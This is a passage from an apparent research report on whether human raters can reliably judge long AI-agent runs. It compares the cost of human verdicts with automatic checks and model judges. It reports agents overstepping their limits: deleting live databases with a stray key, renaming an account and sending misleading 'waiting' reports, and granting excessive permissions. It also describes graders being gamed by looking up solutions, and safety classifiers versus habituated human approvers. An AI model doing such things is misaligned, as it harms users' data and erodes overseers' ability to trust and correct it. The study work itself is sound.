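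SHADE-Arena, one of the nine datasets, is the most relevant here because it is about sabotage by agents. The majority vote of unassisted lay raters was right on 42% of its items, and GPT-5-mini was right on 58%.

### From users to paid raters

Many of these participants were volunteers, office workers or young programmers rather than raters, and some said they would put in less effort in everyday life. A company that collects training data can select and train its raters, give them a rubric and more time, and drop those who do badly. Good raters may therefore miss fewer errors than these users did.

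Practice and feedback seem to help. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had fared, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent, and they were more likely to understand the results. The improvement among Jain and colleagues' paid raters also suggests that practice and feedback help, although weaker raters may have left the pool in the meantime. Giving such feedback requires someone to know the right answer, which is easy with planted defects but takes much more work with real trajectories.

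Pay and training alone are not enough to make raters catch errors reliably. Wen and colleagues' raters practised on warm-up examples and earned up to twice as much for a correct verdict on a story, and up to nine times as much on a program. They still accepted roughly half to two-thirds of the trained models' wrong outputs. The undergraduates in Qi and colleagues' pilot study completed a calibration round but still reached only moderate agreement on which steps contained mistakes. By contrast, with repeated readings and joint reviews, only about 5% of OSReward's rechecked labels were wrong.

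Raters are also at a disadvantage to users because they judge work that somebody else asked for. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, an aquarium charges different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation for their own family, one using the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Even an expert, attentive rater could not tell from the request which calculation was right for the user.

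Experience on the job may also make raters worse at catching errors. Half of the actions in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and a third of the coding tasks contained a silent defect, so participants had reason to stay suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how experienced developers take shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests.

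Most of these experiments used a fixed set of faults. An agent that learns from raters' verdicts would gradually stop making the mistakes they catch and keep making the ones they miss, so a detection rate measured before training could be too high by the end of it. Among these experiments, only Wen and colleagues' measured raters before and after such training, and the dispute over its set-up leaves the size of the decline in detection uncertain.

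## What the use of agents shows about side effects and late failures

The people in these experiments were usually shown material that contained the fault, and they judged it within minutes. In ordinary use, an agent may also damage something that nobody thinks to check, or write code whose defects appear weeks after someone has accepted it. Evidence on these two problems comes from incident reports, the public history of software projects, and companies' records of how people supervise agents.

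### Three unwanted changes

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code during a routine task and used it to reach the database, which it deleted along with the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the agent apologised afterwards, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

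A company will soon notice that its live database is gone. A rater who read every command would probably notice the deletion too, because using a stray key to delete a database looks obviously wrong. But a rater who saw only the code that the agent wrote for its routine task would have no reason to mark it down, and that code could pass a test. Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, so someone would have had to refuse the command before it ran.

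In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test copy, and backups recovered only part of the data. The agent reported the loss itself. Its words, which translate as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," are quoted in the headline of a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

In this case the developer learned of the harm from the agent's message, which was accurate. The commands would have been harder to judge because clearing a test database is ordinary work. A reviewer would have had to notice which database the agent was connected to, and a trace may not show that. A program could check this more easily and refuse any destructive command sent to the live database's address.

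The best-documented case happened in a simulated software company, so it did no real damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reconstructs it from the complete log. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

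Nobody in the simulation noticed. The reports of waiting were misleading because the question had never reached Alex, but each sounds reasonable on its own. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A rater could find both in the log, but would find them much faster with a list of everything the agent had changed. An automatic check for a copied repository and a running server would correctly fail the run. But it would give the same score to an agent that had waited just as long without renaming anything, so training on that score could not teach an agent to leave accounts alone.

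### What incident reports leave out

These cases cannot show how often agents cause such harm, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong and news outlets choose the dramatic failures. Typical examples are Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* and *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. People who lose months of work notice and have a reason to write about it. If an agent loosens one permission or changes one customer's address, nobody may ever find out. Incident reports therefore over-represent sudden, obvious deletions and under-represent the subtle side effects that raters are most likely to miss.

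Many reports also rely on the affected person's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives a plausible cause. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so deleting what seems to be a temporary folder can remove files somewhere else. If that is what happened, a person could have read the whole command without knowing what it would delete.

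Companies have the opposite incentive, to publish cases that their safeguards caught. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three such cases from the company's own work. Auto mode replaces the user's approval of each action with a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. In one case, it stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and deleting training jobs that occupied hundreds of GPUs. In another, it stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed.

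The third case is less dramatic but more relevant to rewards. A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A test of whether the user could read the bills would have missed the excess permissions, just as the test in the billing task misses the deleted invoices.

### Agent-written code after people accept it

Late failures are easier to count than side effects, at least in software. Agents propose code to public projects in *pull requests*, sets of changes that a project can accept, or *merge*. The project's history records who later changed each line and when. Researchers can use this history to follow agents' code for months and compare it with code that people contributed to the same projects.

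In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took pull requests merged into popular projects up to June 2025 and checked whether another pull request fixed that specific change within the following 30 days. Two people labelled 50 possible pairs of change and repair, and agreed on 45. A language model, which agreed with human labels about as often, judged the rest. Of 2,012 pull requests by agents, 3.7% needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of 4,063 by people. Within the same project, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). These rates are minimums because the method misses repairs made later or in other files.

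Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They report *hazard ratios*, where a value above 1 means that later work changes or deletes agents' lines sooner than people's. For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference. For corrections such as bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

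Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found a more favourable result for agents. They followed the code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. Agents' lines changed later than people's when every pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.75 to 0.93), but there was no significant difference when every line counted equally. The weighting matters because a few pull requests are very large. One contributed 41.6% of all the lines written by Devin, one of the agents studied. Bug fixes and other corrections made up 35.6% of the later work on agents' code and 32.5% of the later work on people's.

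To test how far such results depend on the method, the same researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis on one dataset in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But lines in one project often change together, and when the researchers allowed for this, Devin's code changed sooner in only 3 of the 22. Comparisons within projects showed no difference for Devin. For the other agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every version pointed towards their code lasting longer than people's.

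They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. Again they found no clear difference in the overall rate of change, but whether they found the higher rate of corrections depended on how software sorted bug fixes from other work. Sorting by keywords agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed with them about as well as a second person did (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller combined rules with a language model, and their labels matched one author's on a sample of 100 with a kappa of 0.94, so this criticism may not invalidate their finding.

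These studies suggest that agents' merged code needs correcting somewhat more often than people's, but they do not support the fear that it generally fails after a few weeks. Most changes to code are not repairs anyway. Most of the code studied came from agents of 2025, and later agents may do better or take on harder work.

A fault that is repaired late may still have been visible when the code was merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so nobody may have looked at them. Xia and Miller found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review, agents' lines changed about 6% faster relative to people's. This is an association across projects, and together the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation.

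Comparing reviewed with unreviewed code inside a project doesn't show the effect of review either. Within projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later repair. Difficult changes attract more comments and also break more often, so review probably didn't cause the faults.

Automatic tools could have flagged some problems at the time. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner over the code before and after each change. Agents introduced 1.51 times as many serious warnings per line of code as humans did. Such scanners raise false alarms, but they can flag a problem before a user runs into it.

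### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

People also catch problems that automatic checks miss, although the evidence so far seems to favour the checks. In two studies by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, people rejected code that had passed its tests.

In the larger study, METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests for each. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch.

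The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as full marks, and a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24.2 points below their scores from the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

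Some rejections were about style, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because patches broke other parts of the program or passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its patches passed without properly solving the problem. When maintainers checked a sample of patches that had failed the tests, they found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 problems.

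METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had a single attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own staff, rather than maintainers, reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors that standard tools can detect, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original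 tasks took.

People did well here under favorable conditions. The maintainers knew their projects, and each patch was short. The human solutions in the larger study changed about 17 lines on average. Reviewers judged the finished change and did not have to read the steps the agent took to reach it.

The maintainers' verdicts would still make a noisy training reward, because they rejected about a third of the human patches even though the projects had once merged all of them. In everyday use, a rejection can have even less to do with quality. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. Some pull requests are rejected because another contributor has already solved the same problem.

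### How people supervise agents at work

Most organisations in 2025 avoided the problem of judging long runs by keeping runs short. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who had built 86 agents in full or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, including 47% who said it takes fewer than five.

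In the same survey, 74% of 31 answers named people as a way of checking the agent's work. The question allowed several choices, and 52% named model judges and 42% named fixed rules. The survey shows that human checking is common, but it didn't measure how much of the checking people do. Even so, the paper's summary says that three-quarters of deployed agents rely mainly on human evaluation, and commentators often repeat this.

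According to the interviews, teams keep people involved because much of the work agents do can't be checked quickly. Coding is an exception because compilers and tests give quick answers. One agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its developers learn of mistakes only later, through lost money or delays for patients. Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. Some allow it only to read data or write reports, and others have it work in an isolated copy of the system before any changes reach the live one.

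Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events at Berkeley, so these percentages may not hold for other companies. Still, the step limits change what "human evaluation" means, because a person who checks the work after every ten steps never has to judge a 400-step trajectory. Widespread human checking is therefore poor evidence that people can judge long trajectories.

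Coding agents have since come to run for longer with less supervision. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, perhaps because a plan gives them a real choice to think about, although some of those rejections may only be requests for adjustments.

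In another Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked. They refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have helped very little.

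The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hossain and colleagues had predicted this kind of habituation. Each request contained the full command, so the testers had the evidence in front of them.

One reason to discount the comparison is that Anthropic published it to promote auto mode. Another is that the testers worked on code that was not their own and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. The company also did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a filter that blocks every command would score 100%. These objections mainly weaken the claim that the classifier is better. They do less to weaken the finding that people approve dangerous commands when requests keep coming.

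Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

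The amount of work to review is also growing. *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (Lee, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's engineering team, which merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes each, reading 30,000 changes a day would occupy more than 300 people full time. Lee notes that the number of merged changes does not measure the human effort that went into them. Anthropic's report on its own workforce, cited in *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026), gives a partial indication of that effort. Over six months, the share of the company's agent sessions devoted to managing other agents, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22%.

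### Who could have caught what

Two questions separate these cases. Could a rater have seen the fault when the agent finished, and could a program have caught it?

| Case | A rater | An automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database deleted with a stray key | Yes, from the commands, but not from the finished code | A ban on deleting live data would work, but a test of the code would not |
| Live database mistaken for a test copy | Only if the trace showed which database it was | Yes, by the database's address |
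| Account renamed in the simulated company | Yes, in the full log | Only by comparing accounts before and after |
| Full control granted instead of billing access | Yes, with knowledge of the roles | Yes, Anthropic's classifier blocked it |
| Patches that maintainers rejected | Yes, from the patch itself | The existing tests missed them, though style tools could catch some |
| Bugs repaired weeks after the merge | Sometimes, but often nobody had recorded a review | Partly, for instance with security scanners |

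To catch most of the side effects, a program needs a rule that covers them. A rule that protects databases won't catch a renamed account, for example. A rater can object to the renaming without having foreseen it, but only if the trace records it and the rater is still paying attention.

One could also wait and score the work again to catch late bugs, as the theory of delayed outcomes suggests. Half of the repairs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, so even a short wait would reveal many of these bugs. Turning the repairs into a reward automatically is harder. In their full sample, a later fix touched the same file after 22.9% of agents' pull requests, but it repaired the agent's own change after only 4.5%. A program that penalised the agent for every later fix to the same file would be wrong about four times out of five, unless a person or a model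 first compared the two changes.

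## What a human verdict costs compared with an automatic check

A person could tell which later fixes repair an agent's mistake and which merely touch the same file, but a developer would have to pay that person for every pair of changes they read. An automatic check is expensive to build but cheap to run. Which is cheaper overall depends mainly on how long a human verdict takes and how many attempts the check will score.

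### The price of a verdict

WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons took about ten minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours in total. If each had taken an hour, as GDPval's do, the total would have been about 21,500 hours, or twelve people working full time for a year.

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's summary of 3,262 rates on 49 platforms, reports that median advertised pay for this kind of work was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives higher advertised rates for specialists, up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $400 for civil rights attorneys. At $50 an hour, WebGPT's comparisons would cost about $180,000 today, and the same number of hour-long comparisons would cost about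 $1.1 million.

Developers pay more than the advertised wage because an intermediary company recruits, vets and supervises the raters. Mercor, one of the largest such companies, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). At that ratio, an hour for which the rater earns $50 costs the developer about $75. Paid training and work that the developer later discards add to that cost.

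Wages also differ widely between platforms. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates range from $24 to $300 an hour, a 12.5-fold difference. Any estimate that assumes a single wage could therefore be several times too high or too low.

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct published comparison of labelling costs. It estimates the cost of labelling one trace in several datasets, assuming $20 an hour. The table repeats its estimates for TRAIL and Who&When, adds OSReward on the same basis, and recalculates all three at the median wage and at the top rate for software engineers.

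| Dataset | Human time per trace | At $20 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL (every error) | 115 minutes | $38 | $96 | $230 |
| OSReward (completion) | 43 minutes | $14 | $36 | $86 |
| Who&When (decisive error) | 27.5 minutes | $9 | $23 | $55 |

Ma and colleagues describe the 27.5 minutes for Who&When as time per annotator, but it is the total for all three experts. Their figure of $9.20 per trace is therefore right at their assumed wage of $20 an hour. The wage is the larger problem, because it is below the typical range for this work, and these annotators were software engineers, graduate students and experts on AI agents.

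Much of the cost comes from repeated checking. At the median wage, the first reading of a TRAIL trace costs a developer $29, and the later rounds of checking raise the total to $96.

### The price of a check

An automatic reward requires someone to write a task, build an environment for the agent to act in, and write a *grader*, the program that scores the result. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell environments. Several gave the same price range of $200 to $2,000 per task, including the grader. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

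The environment can cost much more than the task. The Information reports that developers are teaching models to use office software such as Salesforce (customer records), Zendesk (customer support) and Cerner (health records). An agent in training can't practise on a hospital's real records, so it needs a copy of the software. Barber and Denain put the price at about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website and about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copy can serve hundreds of tasks, and spread over 300 tasks, these prices come to about $67 and $1,000 per task. An exclusive task or environment costs four to five times as much.

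Graders seldom work at first. Agents find ways to score without doing the task, such as looking up the solution or opening a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to rule this out. The task also has to be neither too easy nor too hard, because training compares attempts at the same task and provides no learning signal if they all pass or all fail. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the agent never succeeds, the seller may need to have another person solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible.

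A bad task also wastes computing time. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what developers would soon be spending to train on one task. They assumed 64 attempts of a projected 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five training runs. A developer who saves $900 by buying a $100 task instead of a $1,000 one could therefore lose more than twice that amount in computing. Erdil and colleagues run Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have an interest in persuading developers to pay more for tasks.

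Other guesses vary widely. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog includes an estimate of 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, costing $10 to $1,000 in total. One participant thought this was too low by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Some of these costs also apply to human grading. The agent that repairs the billing program needs a copy of the program and a description of the bug whether a person or a test scores the result. Automatic grading adds only the cost of writing the test and making it hard to cheat. A fair comparison would therefore count only part of a task's price, although nobody in Barber and Denain's interviews gave a separate price for the grader.

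### The break-even point

Suppose an agent will make $N$ attempts at a task. Let $F$ be the cost of building the check and $c$ the cost of running it once. If people score the attempts instead, let $f$ be the share of attempts that they judge, $h$ the hours per verdict and $w$ the hourly pay. People then cost $N f h w$ in total, while the check costs $F + N c$. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{F}{f h w - c}$$

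The check is cheaper for any larger number of attempts. If $fhw$ is no greater than $c$, people are always cheaper. When raters compare attempts in pairs, $h$ is half the time one comparison takes.

The table assumes that the check costs $1,000 to build and almost nothing to run. Five seconds is about how long it took to compare two video clips in 2017. Fourteen minutes is the longest average time for a single reading in OSReward, and 35 minutes is typical of a search for the cause of a failure in *LongRCA Bench*.

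| Verdict | Cost per verdict | Break-even if people judge every attempt | Break-even if they judge 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds at $15 an hour | $0.02 | 48,000 attempts | 4.8 million attempts |
| 14 minutes at $50 an hour | $12 | 86 attempts | 8,600 attempts |
| 35 minutes at $50 an hour | $29 | 34 attempts | 3,400 attempts |
| 1 hour at $60 an hour | $60 | 17 attempts | 1,700 attempts |

An automatic check recovers the cost of building it sooner when trajectories are long, because they take longer to read and often need a more expensive reader, while the cost of running a test hardly changes. This makes it hard to tell whether developers switch from human verdicts to automatic checks as the reward because of cost or because raters struggle to judge long trajectories. If a developer drops human verdicts because each one takes an expert an hour, the reason is cost, but the verdict takes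 an hour because long trajectories are hard to judge. A rater who had only five minutes would cost little but would often be wrong.

Unreliable raters also cost more, because the usual remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. If each rater is right 75% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. Five raters cost five times as much as one, so an automatic check that replaces five raters pays for itself after a fifth as many attempts as one that replaces a single rater. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, the extra verdicts improve accuracy much less.

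The cost of an automatic check may also grow with the task. If a check costs $20,000, the price of the most complex software tasks, the break-even point against a one-hour human verdict rises from 17 attempts to 333. Automation therefore pays off sooner on longer tasks only if the cost of checks rises more slowly than the cost of verdicts.

Erdil and colleagues assume 320 attempts. At the median wage, having people judge every attempt costs more than a $1,000 automatic check if each verdict takes more than about four minutes, and far more if verdicts take much longer. But if people judge only 1% of attempts and a reward model scores the rest, the three or four human verdicts cost about $200 in total, even if each takes an hour.

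The lower cost of automatic checks therefore explains why developers would not pay people to judge every attempt, which even Christiano and colleagues never planned to do. It explains less easily why developers would replace a reward model trained on a small sample of human verdicts. That method is cheap only if the reward model can predict verdicts on the other 99% of attempts well enough to train on, which depends partly on the quality of the human verdicts. If long trajectories require people to judge 10% of attempts, the break-even point for a one-hour verdict falls to about 170.

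### Waiting for the verdicts

The formula leaves out time. Suppose each update of the agent uses 64 attempts at each of 64 tasks, or 4,096 attempts. If a rater needs an hour to judge each attempt, 512 raters would need a full eight-hour day to judge them all. The same participant in the Redwood Research discussion guessed that developers want around 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The verdicts alone would then take 100 working days, or 20 weeks, and developers would have to find other uses for their computers while they waited.

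At $60 an hour, the verdicts for this run would cost $24.6 million, while checks for its 6,400 tasks would cost $6.4 million. A large developer could afford either. The verdicts would come to about 0.1% of the $19.18 billion that TechSpot reports OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. They would be much harder to afford at a larger scale, because each $60 verdict costs eight times as much as the attempt it judges ($7.50 by Erdil and colleagues' figures). A developer that spent $1 billion on attempts would have to pay raters $8 billion to judge them.

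A reward model avoids most of the cost and delay because it can score attempts without waiting for raters. But raters still have to judge new attempts from time to time as the agent's behaviour changes. Judging 5% of the attempts in this run would take about 20,500 verdicts, close to the number of comparisons in WebGPT, and would cost $1.2 million.

### Model judges

A developer can also have a language model read the trace and score it. OpenAI's o1 labelled traces in MAST, a dataset of failures in teams of agents, for an average of $1.80 each, with a range of $0.37 to $4.14 depending on the system that produced them. Ma and colleagues, who quote these figures, note that people also checked some of the labels, at an unreported cost. Because o1 dates from 2024, a current judge may cost quite a different amount.

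The next table compares the cost of scoring one task with human verdicts that take an hour and cost $60 each, a judge that costs $1.80 per attempt, and an automatic check that costs $1,000 to build. It leaves out the costs of training a reward model and writing the judge's rubric.

| Method | 64 attempts | 320 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge every attempt | $3,840 | $19,200 | $60,000 |
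| People judge 1%, a reward model scores the rest | $38 | $192 | $600 |
| A model judges every attempt | $115 | $576 | $1,800 |
| A model judges every attempt, people audit 1% | $154 | $768 | $2,400 |
| Automatic check | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Automatic check, people audit 1% | $1,038 | $1,192 | $1,600 |

The judge is cheaper than the check for up to about 560 attempts. A professional needs several hours to write a rubric, which could add a few hundred dollars to the judge's cost and lower the break-even point to perhaps 400 attempts.

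Model judges are cheap, but they make mistakes, as the hard cases in OSReward showed. Ma and colleagues tested 25 ways of detecting errors in traces, including model judges. They report that these methods struggle with subtle errors, and that the step where a chain of errors begins is among the hardest to detect.

Even 90% accuracy can be too low for a training reward when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, and the judge is wrong on 10% of successes and 10% of failures. It passes 45 of the 50 successes, but also 95 of the 950 failures, so about two-thirds of the attempts it rewards are failures. If the agent succeeded half the time, the same judge would pass 450 successes and only 50 failures. New tasks tend to have low success rates, since developers accept tasks on which the agent succeeds 2–3% of the time.

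The same calculation applies to a human rater who is right 90% of the time, and most people in the experiments were less accurate than that. It also explains why a developer might pay $1,000 for a check when a judge costs $115, since a test that wrongly passed only 1% of failures would, in the same example, reward about 10 failures alongside the 50 successes. The first requirement for one of Barber and Denain's interviewees was that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved".

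A check of the final result can also miss mistakes, as Ma and colleagues' data show. Their agents solve escape-room puzzles that software assembles from small tasks with known answers, so the software can label every action as right or wrong at almost no extra cost. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the faulty actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. A reward for solving the puzzle would treat those actions as correct. Labelling each action avoids this, but it works only because the researchers designed the puzzles to allow it.

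### Where the human work went

At the median wage, $1,000 pays for 20 hours of work, so much of the price of an automatic check goes to human judgement. The developer pays for that judgement once per task instead of once per attempt, because someone decides what counts as a correct repair of the billing program before the agent starts.

Outside software, most professional work has no test that a program can run. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how AI companies have tried to create such tests by paying professionals to write down exactly what makes a piece of work good. One of them, identified as Katya, was a former journalist who had lost her content marketing job to AI. On her first project for Mercor, she and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for judging answers.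 Each task took several hours, and other people reviewed the results.

A list of criteria lets a model judge score any number of answers without another human verdict, though the scores are only as good as the criteria and the judge. Like a test, the list is cheaper than human verdicts because the expensive work of writing it happens once.

People still judge finished work. Katya's next project was to rate chatbot conversations with users, for example on whether the tone was suitable. In December 2026, the AITraining.jobs listing *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* advertised for people to check coding agents' changes and grade failures such as missed edge cases and weak tests.

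Companies that sell human labour have responded to demand for training environments. Barber and Denain report that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments as well. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds them (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers outsource much of the work of copying websites, which is slow, routine engineering.

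Spending on environments has grown quickly, but the figures are rough. The Information reports that Fleet, a start-up that sells copies of popular apps, went from $1 million in annualised revenue in late 2025 to more than $60 million by April 2026. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was paying coding and computer-use vendors only tens of millions a year. Both Anthropic figures may be right, since the first was a plan and the second leaves out environments that Anthropic builds itself.

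Spending on human labour has not fallen as developers have adopted automatic rewards. Scale AI, once the leading supplier of human-labelled data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. The published figures do not divide this revenue between comparisons, rubrics and environments, so they do not show how far human comparisons have declined. But they are evidence against the idea that developers turned to automatic rewards to spend less on human labour overall.

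Now that people write tasks instead of giving verdicts, someone has to check the quality of the tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is fairly easy, and that managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. One researcher worried that contractors were having language models write the tasks. Reviewing a task is easier than reviewing a trajectory in one respect, since the reviewer reads an instruction and a grader instead of 400 steps. But a mistake in a grader can affect the scores of all 320 attempts, whereas a rater's mistake affects only one.

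## Why developers changed the reward

Developers now reward agents mostly through automatic checks, even though a reward model trained on a small sample of human verdicts often costs less. Cost alone therefore does not explain the change, and at least four explanations are worth testing.

Developers may have changed the reward because raters could not judge the work. If so, we would expect them to have given up human comparisons first for long trajectories and kept them for short tasks that people judge well. Another possible reason is that automatic checks became easy to run. In that case, developers should have adopted checks wherever they could, even for work that raters judge easily, and kept using human preferences for everything else. Reward models may also have been too easy to exploit, so training found outputs that scored well without being good. If that was the main problem, developers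 should have restricted reward models even where they had no check to replace them. Finally, there may have been little to change, because models that act had usually learned from environment rewards anyway. If so, researchers should have been training agents on such rewards before WebGPT and alongside it.

### Agents that learned from checks all along

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues published *World of Bits* in 2017, the same year as Christiano and colleagues' work on video clips. Its agents used a mouse and keyboard on about 100 small web pages, for tasks ranging from clicking a named button to booking a flight. A short program in each page returned a reward between −1 and 1. People contributed demonstrations for the agents to imitate but did not score what the agents did.

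Yao, Chen and colleagues released *WebShop* in 2022, about seven months after WebGPT. It is a simulated shop with more than a million real products and some 12,000 written requests from crowd workers. When the agent buys something, a program compares the product with the request:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{matching attributes} + \text{matching options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}$$

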